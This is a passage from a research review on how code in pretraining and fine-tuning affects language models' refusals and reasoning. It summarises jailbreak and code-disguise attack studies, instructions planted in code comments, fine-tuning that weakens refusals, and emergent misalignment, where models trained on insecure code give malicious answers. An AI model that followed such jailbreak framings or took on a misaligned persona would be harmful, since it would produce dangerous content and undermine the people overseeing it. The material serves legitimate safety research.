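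The calculation also shows why comparing one model trained with code to one trained without it is nearly useless. If removing code really lowered the rate by 0.9 points, a researcher who trained a single model on each recipe would still find the code-free model worse about 43 per cent of the time. Chang and colleagues compared single models across all pairs of recipes. The order was the opposite of that given by the six-model averages in 23 per cent of comparisons, and in 45 per cent for the pairs whose averages were closest.

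### Errors by the judge

The published intervals in the first table overlap almost completely, but they measure a different kind of uncertainty from the one needed to compare the recipes, so the overlap isn't evidence that the recipes are equivalent.

Two of the authors audited the judge, WildGuard, by labelling 400 answers from across the 25 recipes by hand, without seeing its labels. After weighting the sample to represent all the answers, they estimated that 30 per cent were non-refusals, whereas WildGuard's labels gave 55 per cent. WildGuard missed very few real non-refusals, but the authors agreed with only 53 per cent of its non-refusal labels. To correct the rates based on WildGuard's labels, the researchers multiplied them by the share of its non-refusal labels that the audit had confirmed, calculated separately for each of the two sources of prompts.

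An audit of 400 answers can't determine these factors precisely, and the published intervals reflect that uncertainty. But the same two factors apply to every recipe. If both were a tenth too high, the corrected rates for Dolma 1.7 with and without code would both fall by a tenth, from 28.7 and 28.2 per cent to about 25.8 and 25.4. The gap between them would hardly change, so an error shared by every recipe matters for estimating how often these models fail, but not for ranking the recipes.

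The intervals also leave out the variation between runs, which is the uncertainty that does matter for comparing recipes. They would be just as wide if Magnusson and colleagues had done a hundred runs of each recipe. The correction neither strengthens nor weakens the comparison, because it shrinks the gaps between recipes and the variation between runs by roughly the same proportion.

A harder problem to correct is that WildGuard's errors may differ between recipes. If it mislabelled refusals more often for models trained without code, it would hide some of the benefit of removing code. The audit found no sign of such a difference, but it included only about 16 answers per recipe, and Chang and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the error rates are equal. The recipe accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in how often models failed to refuse when measured with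 WildGuard's uncorrected labels, but only 23 per cent with labels from a second judge, Qwen3Guard. Some of the apparent differences between recipes may therefore come from how WildGuard labels the answers.

### Which prompts succeed

Two models can each fail on half of a set of prompts without failing on the same half. Chang and colleagues were mainly interested in whether models fail on the same prompts, and their results make it harder to attribute particular jailbreaks to particular training data.

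They calculated each model's non-refusal rate on each of 3,212 prompts, then calculated the correlation between two models' rates, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from one prompt to the next.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with separate post-training | 0.984 |
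| The same recipe, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. So although the recipe substantially affects how often a model fails, it has little effect on which prompts make it fail. Chang and colleagues could always identify a model's pretraining run from among 75 candidates using its list of rates. When they tried to identify only the recipe, using runs the method hadn't seen, they succeeded for 24 of 50 models.

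The models pretrained without code have a typical pattern of failures. Their average correlation with models from the other 24 recipes is 0.801, the highest of any recipe, compared with 0.792 for the complete Dolma 1.7. If code had made certain jailbreaks possible, we might expect code-free models to resist those prompts and so to have a more unusual pattern. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because 17 of the other 24 recipes also lack a dedicated source of code, so the average mostly compares the code-free models with similar ones.

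Chang and colleagues also investigated why runs on the same data diverge. They pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, so the initial parameters and data order were identical. The correlation between models from these runs averaged only 0.844, much closer to the figure for different runs than to that for a shared run. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. In a separate check, two such runs already had slightly different parameters after the first training step. When runs shared only the initial parameters, or only the data order, their models were no more alike than those from unrelated runs.

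Using the same seed for the models trained with and without code is unlikely to reduce the noise much, because runs with the same seed don't have closely matching patterns of failures even when their data are identical. Averaging over more runs is more reliable.

If a single jailbreak works on a model trained with code and fails on one trained without it, that is weak evidence about the effect of code, because two models trained on the same data often differ in the same way. When a prompt got past one model at least nine times in ten, it did the same to a model from another run of the same recipe only 61 per cent of the time, and to a model from a different recipe 59 per cent of the time.

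### Small models and prompts in prose

No other published study appears to have varied the amount of code in pretraining and then measured refusals. Chang and colleagues say that earlier studies of chance variation in safety had never compared whole pretraining runs. The closest study they cite, by Lu and colleagues (2026), compared branches of a single run that differed only in the last 1 per cent of their tokens. After identical post-training, the branches differed in their refusals, so even a small change in pretraining data may matter if it comes late. Some developers raise the share of code towards the end of pretraining, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3, but the Dolma comparison doesn't test this.

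The small size of the models is a serious limitation. Chang and colleagues post-trained smaller versions from one recipe and found that the judged non-refusal rate fell from 78 per cent at 150 million parameters to 70 per cent at 300 million and 49 per cent at 1 billion. When refusals change this quickly with size, we can't assume that code would have the same effect in a model hundreds of times larger. The amount of code is also tiny by current standards. Pretraining on the complete Dolma recipe used between 12 and 17 billion tokens of code, while SmolLM3, itself a small model, was trained on about a hundred times as many.

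A loss of general ability could also hide an effect of code. Across the 25 recipes, models that scored higher on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning tended to have lower rates of failing to refuse, with a correlation of −0.41. Chang and colleagues didn't test whether this correlation could be due to chance, and one extreme recipe may contribute a lot to it. But if removing code made a model harder to jailbreak and also less capable, and less capable models refuse less reliably, the two effects might partly cancel. The comparison measures only the combined effect, which is what a developer deciding whether to remove code would want to know.

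The prompts are mostly in prose, so the results bear on claim (a), that code in pretraining makes a model refuse less whatever form the request takes. Undisguised harmful requests would also help test that claim, because jailbreak templates test whether a model can be tricked as well as whether it is inclined to refuse. Chang and colleagues collected answers to 1,240 undisguised requests, and the recipe accounted for 62 per cent of the variation, somewhat more than for the jailbreak prompts. They don't report the rates for each recipe, but they have released the judge's labels, so anyone could calculate them.

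Claim (b), about an extra route through code and encodings, remains untested. It could be true even if removing code had no effect on prompts in prose. Researchers could test it on the same models by adding code-formatted versions of the requests. Comparing each model's refusals in code with its own refusals in prose would remove some of the variation between runs, since a model that refuses unusually few requests in prose may also refuse unusually few in code. Testing the 18 models from the three Dolma recipes would take only about 34 GPU-hours, since generating and judging one model's answers to the full set of prompts took less than two.

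However, models this small may not understand the requests. Magnusson and colleagues found that two standard programming tests were too hard to give useful scores for the smaller models in their collection, and a model with 1 billion parameters may not do much better. Larger models would solve this problem but need far more compute. Chang and colleagues cite a set of runs at 7 billion parameters that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each. At that rate, eight runs with code and eight without would take about 240,000 GPU-hours before any safety training began.

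## Does further training on code weaken a finished model's refusals?

On this question, researchers most often cite a comparison of two Meta models with 70 billion parameters each. Llama 2 70B is a general chat model, and CodeLlama 70B is a code-specialised model that Meta developed from it. Ren and colleagues tried the same 520 harmful requests on both, in each of their three code formats. The table gives the attack success rates.

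| Format | Llama 2 70B | CodeLlama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to prose | 40% | 93% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 93% |
| Furthest from prose | 70% | 82% |

They concluded from the gap in the first row that fine-tuning a model for a domain can increase the safety risks in that domain. The other two rows support this much less. The 3-point gap in the intermediate format could be chance, and Llama 2 was already so easy to coerce in that format that CodeLlama could hardly have done worse. The 12-point gap in the format furthest from prose is too large to be chance, but weaker models often misread that format, so CodeLlama may just have understood the requests better.

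The comparison also doesn't show how code training changes a finished model, because Meta trained the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, on code and then gave CodeLlama its own post-training. CodeLlama might comply more often because of the code, or because its post-training included fewer relevant safety examples or more practice in carrying out programming instructions. Ren and colleagues don't report how often either model refused the same requests in plain prose, so we don't know whether the difference extends beyond code.

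### Code-specialised models that refuse more often

In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) found CodeLlama 70B to be one of the safest models they tested. They wrote 320 requests for malicious software, applied 11 jailbreak methods to each in turn, and sent the resulting 3,520 prompts to 29 models. CodeLlama 70B refused 77 per cent of them, more than any other open model and almost the same share as OpenAI's o1-preview. The same model can therefore look unusually weak or unusually strong depending on the test. This result doesn't contradict the 93 per cent in the earlier study, because the harmful requests were different and few of the 11 methods present the request as code.

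The study also includes a more closely matched pair, a general chat model and a coding model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both with 236 billion parameters. The coding model refused 54 per cent of the prompts and the chat model 43 per cent. When they did answer, both models averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (complete and harmful), by our calculation from GPT-4o's ratings, so inability to write the programs doesn't explain the difference in refusals. This result is the opposite of the one for Meta's models, but the comparison has the same flaw, because these two models also had different post-training.

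Li and colleagues report that code models as a group refused 71 per cent of the undisguised requests and 52 per cent of the disguised ones, compared with 51 and 41 per cent for general models. That advantage is doubtful, because averaging their results for individual models on the disguised requests gives refusal rates of 49 per cent for the 15 code models and 51 per cent for the 14 general models. Some of the refusals are doubtful too. The smallest code model, with 350 million parameters, refused 40 per cent of the prompts according to one judge and 81 per cent according to another. GPT-4o rated nearly all its other answers incoherent or irrelevant.

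In *Smoke and Mirrors* (2025), Ouyang, Chen and colleagues compared two code-specialised models, CodeLlama 13B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, with five general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They requested malicious software through three tasks: writing a program from a description, filling in a function, and filling in a gap inside existing code. They made each request both openly and with their own method of disguising its purpose. The table shows the average rate at which models in each group produced code that matched the malicious purpose.

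| Task | Open request, general models | Open request, code models | Disguised request, general models | Disguised request, code models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program | 47% | 30% | 77% | 35% |
| Fill in a function | 66% | 61% | 91% | 64% |
| Fill in a gap | 77% | 70% | 82% | 73% |

The code models were harder to coerce in every column, especially when they had to write a whole program. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the models' developers took special safety measures for that task. They point out that Meta fine-tuned CodeLlama on a proprietary dataset and reported that the model was safer than GPT-3.5 in tests by people trying to provoke bad answers.

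Differences in ability could also explain much of this. The two code models are far smaller than the commercial models, and when asked to write a program they often agreed but left the program empty. They did this 97 times in total, while the five general models did it 16 times. Ouyang and colleagues wonder whether this is a deliberate protection, but a small model may also leave out the difficult part because it can't write it. When the task was to fill in a gap, hardly any model refused. With the disguised requests, the non-refusal rate was about 95 per cent for the code models and nearly 100 per cent for the general ones.

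*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested a different kind of coercion. Ten open models had to complete programs whose comments contained planted instructions to write insecure code. The models produced code with a significant weakness 77 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 5 per cent on ordinary tasks. Their susceptibility had no clear connection with how far they specialised in code. However, most of these models had little safety training of any kind, and insecure code looks much like ordinary code, so the test measures how readily they follow instructions more than how reliably they refuse.

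*Code as a Weapon* (Young, 2026) argues that researchers can't yet tell whether coding models refuse more reliably than general ones, because existing tests mix requests for harmful software with requests for harmful knowledge. Separating the two would help rank finished products, but it wouldn't show the effect of the code training, because developers also change a model's safety training, size and purpose when they specialise it.

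### Harmless code compared with other harmless data

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Unforgotten Safety*, comparing several kinds of further training on the same model. They first gave the base version of Llama 2 7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sound harmful. They then trained each copy of this model on school mathematics problems, Python programming, or judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and measured the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests.

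| Further training | Examples | Success rate, harmless data only | Success rate, 10% harmful examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5,000 | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Code | 10,000 | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Film reviews | 5,000 | 6.2% | 78.3% |

Training on harmless code weakened refusals a lot, but training on mathematics weakened them by 20 points more with half as many examples. This suggests that code isn't uniquely harmful to refusals. The exact order of the subjects is less certain, because the published rates have no margins of error and another training run might have given different rates. Alssum and colleagues also report that training on each of the three subjects weakened refusals in Mistral 7B.

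Training on code weakened refusals most when the researchers mixed in harmful examples. However, they used the same percentage for every subject, so the larger code set contained about 1,000 harmful examples and the other two about 500 each. The extra harmful examples, rather than the code, may explain the difference.

Alssum and colleagues attribute the damage to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill because training on a new task changes the parameters that the skill depended on. This can happen with any subject, so it doesn't by itself explain why film reviews did so little harm. The reason may be that a model can learn to label a review with very small changes to its parameters, whereas mathematics and code require long worked answers. Those answers also give the model thousands of examples of immediately doing what the user asked.

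Other research suggests that the particular examples matter more than the broad subject. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), He and colleagues found in 2024 that harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. In their study, training on 100 selected harmless examples raised the attack success rate to over 70 per cent, while 100 random examples from the same data raised it to only 13 per cent.

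In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched for such examples in a much larger dataset. For each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular public dataset for post-training, they calculated the gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. They then removed the fifth of the dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers. Training on the rest made models more resistant to GCG, the search algorithm that Geiping and colleagues used. On a small Qwen model, the attack success rate was 37 per cent, compared with 48 per cent after training on the full dataset and 52 per cent after removing a fifth at random.

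This method removed 17 per cent of the examples in Tulu 3's dedicated coding collection, slightly less than the 20 per cent it removed overall. It removed 8, 17 and 19 per cent of the examples in three mathematics collections. If code were especially bad for refusals, the method should have removed an unusually large share of the coding examples.

The removed examples don't single out code as the problem either. In one mixed collection, the method removed simple requests to write a Python function 1.74 times as often as the average example and calculus problems about half as often. But in the coding collection, it removed general discussions of software design 1.75 times as often as average and answers containing runnable code slightly less often than average. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct tasks may teach a model to comply immediately. They stress that these are only patterns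 in the removed examples and that they haven't tested whether any of these features causes the damage.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and seven colleagues described fine-tuning finished models on 6,000 requests for Python programs, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

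The experiment had two controls. One used a matched set of 6,000 examples with secure code. The other used the same insecure code, but the users said they wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that neither control produced the broad bad behaviour.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code on GPT-4o, which Betley and colleagues had also used, and on three other models. They asked each model eight open questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour.

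| Model | Before further training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered every score by at least 25 points. Training on secure code didn't lower the scores of the two OpenAI models, but it lowered those of the two Qwen models by 11 and 5 points, more than the variation between sampled answers would explain. The Qwen models were fine-tuned with a different procedure, which may have caused the drop. The comparison also doesn't include a version trained on harmless text without code.

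Costa and Vicente also had the models answer a moral questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people, repeating each question ten times. The consistency of the answers fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code and 60 per cent after training on secure code, so most of the drop came from something the two kinds of training shared. That may not be code, because in another experiment training on good medical advice reduced consistency by 26 per cent in both of the Qwen models tested.

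*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found no sign that training GPT-4.1 on secure code leaves a problem that appears only under particular conditions. Various system prompts brought out bad behaviour in versions trained on insecure code, but not in a version trained on secure code. The insecure-code versions were trained with a precaution meant to prevent emergent misalignment, and the precaution does reduce misalignment in the standard test. All but one of the prompts mentioned neither insecure code nor malicious behaviour.

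Training on wrong answers in subjects other than code can cause the same bad behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did, while correct answers in the same subjects did not. They don't conclude that code is inherently safer than advice, because they generated the two kinds of data differently and the code-trained models often answered the test questions with code, which the judge didn't count as misaligned.

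### Lost safety training or a change of character

Giordani argues that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment and returns it to the behavior of the base model. Giordani compared three versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder: the base model, the finished assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code. The finished assistant gave a low probability to a sample answer about wanting to kill people, while the other two gave it similar, much higher probabilities. The insecure-code model's activations resembled the finished assistant's in the early layers and moved closer to the base model's in deeper layers.

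All three versions had trained heavily on code, including the well-behaved one. Code alone evidently doesn't produce this behaviour.

Giordani also compared the gradients from insecure code with those from the same code in an educational setting. The two sets had identical answers and differed only in the users' requests. The gradients within each set tended to point in similar directions, while those from different sets were often unrelated or opposed. This fits the idea that the model learns something about why insecure code is being written, as well as how to write it. The opposition may be exaggerated, because Giordani subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them, which can make two sets that merely differ look opposed.

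Wang and colleagues found evidence for a different explanation, in which the model takes on a bad character it learned about in pretraining. They identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They then repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole cause. The two explanations may still overlap, since that version had been through other post-training that insecure code could have undone.

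Reddy and colleagues tested whether the link between insecure code and malicious answers is visible in the training data. They collected clearly harmful answers that misaligned models had given to questions unrelated to code, then measured how similar the gradients of the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples were to the gradients of those answers. They report the result as an AUC, the probability that a random insecure example is more similar to the harmful answers than a random secure one, where 0.5 is chance.

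| Model | AUC before insecure-code training | AUC after it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

In the misaligned Mistral model, insecure code and malicious answers push the parameters in similar directions, even though the texts have almost nothing in common. The result for Qwen is only slightly better than chance. When the researchers used the misaligned Qwen model to compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, the AUC fell to 0.247, so secure code was usually more similar to the harmful answers than insecure code was.

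The link in Mistral also appeared only after the model had become misaligned, so the method couldn't have identified the dangerous examples in advance. The high AUC may be partly a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. The result still supports the conclusion from the original controls, because both sets of examples are Python code and the model treats them very differently.

### Code, its implications, or any further training

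Emergent misalignment, in which a model gives malicious answers to innocent questions, is only indirect evidence about how easily someone who tries can get harmful answers from a model. Betley and colleagues found that their models trained on insecure code behaved differently from jailbroken models that accept harmful requests. The experiments show that training on code can change a model's character, but we can't use the misalignment scores to estimate how much more often it will fail to refuse harmful requests.

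Further training in general explains the weakened refusals better than code does. Harmless mathematics weakened them more than harmless code, and the search through Tulu 3 didn't find coding examples to be worse than the rest. A developer who fine-tunes a safe model on ordinary code should expect its refusals to weaken, but switching to another subject wouldn't reliably prevent this. Emergent misalignment depends on what the answers imply about the assistant giving them. The same insecure code had different effects when the user had asked for it, and bad medical advice could also cause misalignment.

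These experiments are small, and code itself might have an effect that appears only with much more training. Alssum and colleagues used 10,000 coding examples, whereas CodeLlama's extra training used 500 billion tokens, 85 per cent of them code, according to Ouyang and colleagues. To test this, researchers could train separate copies of one finished model on code, mathematics or ordinary prose, using equal and much larger amounts of each and repeating each run several times. If the copies trained on code refused less than the others even when the requests were in prose, code itself would be the likely cause. If they differed only on requests written as code, a better ability to interpret those requests might be enough to explain the difference.

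## What does a model gain from code besides the ability to program?

Many developers believe that training on code improves reasoning in general. If they are right, leaving code out would weaken a model at more than programming. Experiments support a weaker claim. A moderate amount of code seems to help with some tasks, especially those that require a strict format, but it often reduces a model's knowledge of facts, and researchers disagree about its effect on mathematics.

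*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists plausible reasons that earlier researchers gave for expecting a benefit from code: it is logically consistent, it builds large structures out of small parts, and it is less ambiguous than prose. The early evidence came from comparing finished models. In 2022, Fu and colleagues speculated that code was partly responsible for the better reasoning of a new series of GPT-3 models, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen recount in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2025). Such comparisons can't settle whether code helps, because finished models differ in many ways besides their training on code.

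### The first experiments

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) pretrained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on about 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with two models that another team had pretrained on text alone, one of the same size and one with 13 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

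| Test | Text only, 2.6B | Text only, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Law examination | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Questions about code | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

The model trained on code did better than the text-only model of the same size on every test, and better than the much larger one on every test except logic. But most of the gains are small. The logic scores are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the test had only 22 questions and that the model trained on code got just one more right than the smaller text-only model. Training on code also lowered a reading-comprehension score from 15.3 to 8.7 out of 100.

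A more basic flaw in the comparison is that the models received different amounts of training. Petty and colleagues estimate that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion. The models also differed in their vocabularies and some training settings. The extra training could explain the gains even if code is no better than prose.

Ma and colleagues also tried adding code during fine-tuning instead of pretraining. This raised the smaller text-only model's scores on logic and law but lowered them on science and analogies, so they concluded that code improves general reasoning more when added during pretraining.

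*To Code, or Not To Code?* describes a better-controlled experiment. The researchers pretrained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying only the share of code, from zero to 100 per cent. The table gives the change in scores relative to the model without code.

| Code share | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
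| 75% | roughly maintained | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 3.4 per cent would raise a score of 50 to 51.7. With only one model for each share of code, a gain that small could be chance. The losses of knowledge at high shares are far too large to be chance, and they are unsurprising, since a model trained only on code has little opportunity to learn who wrote a novel or won a war.

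The study's most quoted result, a gain of 8.2 per cent in reasoning, comes from training in stages. The researchers first trained a model on equal parts code and text, then continued with text that included about 10 per cent code. This model also gained about 4 per cent in world knowledge. A model trained on half code throughout gained only 3.2 per cent in reasoning, so the order of the data mattered as well as the amount. Most of the loss of knowledge seems avoidable if the later training is mainly on prose.

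Code also helped at the end of pretraining. The researchers gave a model a final 40 billion tokens of high-quality data, a fifth of it code, and its reasoning score rose by 3.6 per cent. A final stage without code didn't improve reasoning. The quality of the code also mattered. In a model trained entirely on code, replacing a tenth of the data with machine-written Python that had passed formal checks raised the reasoning score by 9 per cent and the programming score by 45 per cent.

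### Replacing prose or adding to it

When a study compares models trained with and without code, we need to know whether the code replaced some of the prose or was added to it. Petty and colleagues tested both designs. They started with 132 billion tokens of web text, and the table shows what a code share of 50 per cent means in each case.

| Model | Prose (billion tokens) | Code (billion tokens) | Total |
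|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| Code replaces prose | 66 | 66 | 132 |
| Code added to prose | 132 | 132 | 264 |
| Control for the added code | 264 | 0 | 264 |

Replacing prose with code can show how much of a fixed training budget, such as 132 billion tokens, should be code, but not why a score falls. If the second model in the table recalls fewer facts than the first, code may have interfered with what it learned, or the model may simply have been trained on half as much prose.

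Adding code while keeping all the prose tests whether code helps or harms the model. But the third model trained for twice as long as the first, and that alone could improve its scores. The fourth model controls for this because it trained for as long as the third, without any code.

Petty and colleagues used models with 374 million parameters and pretrained five on each mixture, so their results are less likely to be due to chance than those of the earlier studies. Code helped most when the answer had to follow a formal structure. In one task, the model had to translate sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a logical notation. Some of the sentences were harder because they put familiar structures in unfamiliar places. For these, the best-fit line rises by 14.7 points between no code and all code when code replaces prose, and by 16.5 points when code is added to the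 prose.

The improvement seems to have come from models working out more reliably who did what to whom, rather than from learning to close brackets. Models trained on more code didn't generally give answers with better-balanced brackets.

Training on code also improved arithmetic, with larger gains for longer numbers. When code replaced prose, scores peaked at 40 to 50 per cent code and then tended to fall.

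Models trained on more code were worse at other tasks, including turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the meaning that related words share, interpreting indirect answers, and answering general-knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. These losses appeared in both designs, so a shortage of prose can't be the whole explanation. On the harder passive sentences, models given extra prose did better than those given extra code. The researchers suggest that a model learns less about language when prose makes up a smaller share of its training data, even if the amount of prose stays the same.

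They conclude that code helps on balance across a large collection of tasks. Their most detailed statistics, which cover multiple-choice tasks with code replacing prose, are less favourable. Code clearly widened the spread of effects across tasks and increased the largest gains, but the change in the average could have been chance (p = 0.10). The average also weights every task equally, although developers care about some tasks more than others.

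### How much code is enough

Liu and colleagues analysed 92 open models and found that 15 to 25 per cent code was a good compromise between language and programming performance. For language tasks alone, they put the best share at about 8 per cent. Olmo 3, with 7 per cent code, is close to that figure, while SmolLM3 and Soofi S are closer to the 15 to 25 per cent range.

Researchers trained a statistical model to predict language models' test scores from their design and training data. Language models trained on more than 20 to 25 per cent code were predicted to program better but do worse on language tests, including school science questions, pronoun puzzles and completing descriptions of everyday events. This is a correlation, and developers who use a lot of code may make other choices that hurt these scores. To test whether the code share was responsible, the researchers pretrained models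 with 460 million parameters on different data mixtures. The results largely agreed with the predictions, but each model trained on only 10 billion tokens.

An optimum of 8 per cent is compatible with the 25 per cent in *To Code, or Not To Code?*. The earlier study tested no share between zero and 25 per cent, so it couldn't have found a peak at 8. Both studies are consistent with a small amount of code helping and a large amount hurting.

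Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, compared models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters trained on data that was 25, 35 or 45 per cent code. Physical reasoning got worse as the share of code rose. On a test of intuition about everyday objects, the correlation between code share and accuracy was −0.77 for the larger models. The researchers point out that code contains no descriptions of the physical world. Scores rose with code share on social reasoning (a correlation of 0.51) and yes-or-no questions (0.35).

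These correlations come from only nine mixtures, so a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction before we can reasonably rule out chance. The loss in physical reasoning meets that threshold, but the two gains don't.

Even the loss may not be due to code. As the code share rose from 25 to 45 per cent, Fan and colleagues reduced the share of web pages from 65 to 25 per cent and filled the rest with reference works, scientific papers and similar material. Models in the high-code group were trained on far fewer web pages, where people describe spilling drinks and moving furniture. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the two shares always changed together. It also had no mixture without code, so it can't show whether some code is better than none.

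### What kind of code helps

If code does improve reasoning, some programs may help more than others. In *Not All Code Is Equal*, Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted programs by cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) and, separately, by length. They fine-tuned six finished models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 8,087 examples from one complexity level at a time, then gave them six reasoning tests.

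Accuracy usually peaked with fine-tuning on programs of intermediate complexity. The three Qwen models did best with programs that had about ten paths, whether that made the programs unusually simple or unusually complex for their dataset. But a Mistral model did best with very simple or very complex programs, and the Llama models got worse on several tests as complexity rose. Fine-tuning on code often, but not always, gave better results than fine-tuning on prose.

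The paper's main claim is that developers should choose one level of complexity instead of mixing them. In 20 of 24 comparisons, at least one of the five levels gave better results than a mixed set, but we would expect the same number if complexity made no difference. If the six sets were ranked by luck, the mixed set would come first in one sixth of the comparisons, or 4 of 24, and at least one other set would beat it in the remaining 20. The Qwen result is better evidence that complexity matters, because the same peak appeared in two separate datasets.

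In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs, with comments and explanations removed, from documents that mix code with prose, such as a worked problem in finance or physics. They then pretrained models with and without the standalone programs. The training data in both cases included the mixed documents and had the same total number of tokens.

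The standalone programs greatly improved the models' programming but not their general reasoning. Models trained with them scored about 14 per cent lower overall on mathematics. The drop was mostly in competition-style problems and was much smaller on simple word problems. The researchers suggest that the benefits reported in earlier studies came partly from the mixed documents, which earlier researchers had counted as code.

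An older result fits this suggestion. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, the researchers replaced 15 per cent of a code-only model's training data with bug discussions, forum threads and programming notebooks, all of which combine code with explanation. The model's reasoning score rose by 6.3 per cent and its programming score fell by 9.4 per cent. Petty and colleagues, who left the comments in their code, also suspected that code next to a description of what it does might be especially useful.

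### Where the studies disagree

The findings conflict most clearly on mathematics. Code improved arithmetic in Petty and colleagues' models but harmed difficult mathematics in Zhao and colleagues'. The tests were very different, since multiplying two numbers has little in common with solving an olympiad problem. The studies also compared code with different data. Petty and colleagues replaced ordinary web pages with code, while Zhao and colleagues removed code and used more of everything else in the corpus, including proofs and worked solutions. Training on code may well improve mathematics more than training on web pages does, but less than training on mathematics itself.

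The same consideration applies to every experiment that fixes the total amount of training data. The claim that code improves reasoning is incomplete unless we know what data the code replaced. The same code might improve a model if it replaces poor web text but make it worse if it replaces excellent textbooks.

The studies agree more about the drawbacks. Three of them found that code reduces factual knowledge when it displaces too much prose. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of completing descriptions of everyday events, fell with more code in Liu and colleagues' analysis and in the experiments by Fan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. These teams used very different methods, so the finding is unlikely to be an accident of one design.

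Most of the models were too small to show what happens in a modern system. Petty and colleagues used models with 374 million parameters, Fan and colleagues used at most 1 billion, and *To Code, or Not To Code?* used at most 2.8 billion. The largest open models have hundreds of times as many. Models this small can't solve most hard reasoning problems whatever they trained on, so experiments on them can't detect whether code would have helped with those problems. The three studies also trained each model on no more than a few hundred billion tokens, while Olmo 3 was trained on nearly 6 trillion.

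The trends in *To Code, or Not To Code?* were similar at both model sizes tested, and its researchers believed the findings "should hold true for larger model sizes and token budgets", according to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*. Fan and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, the amount of code was only weakly correlated with accuracy in their smaller models (0.12) but negatively correlated with it in the larger ones (−0.68). Filtering web pages for educational content raised scores on tests of this kind by 5.0 points at the smaller size and lowered them by 4.4 points at the larger.

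Zhao and colleagues' experiment is closest to current practice because it uses a large corpus and carefully separates code from mixed documents. I would give it the most weight on whether standalone programs improve reasoning, though one team's result on one corpus doesn't settle the question. Twist and colleagues used larger models than most, but they studied fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, which can't show what a model gains from pretraining on billions of tokens of code.

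### What removing code would cost

Training on code clearly improves programming ability. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, the model trained without code scored zero on programming tests, and scores rose steadily with the share of code in the training data. Zhao and colleagues found that removing standalone programs substantially lowered performance on every programming benchmark, even though the training data still included documents that mixed code with prose.

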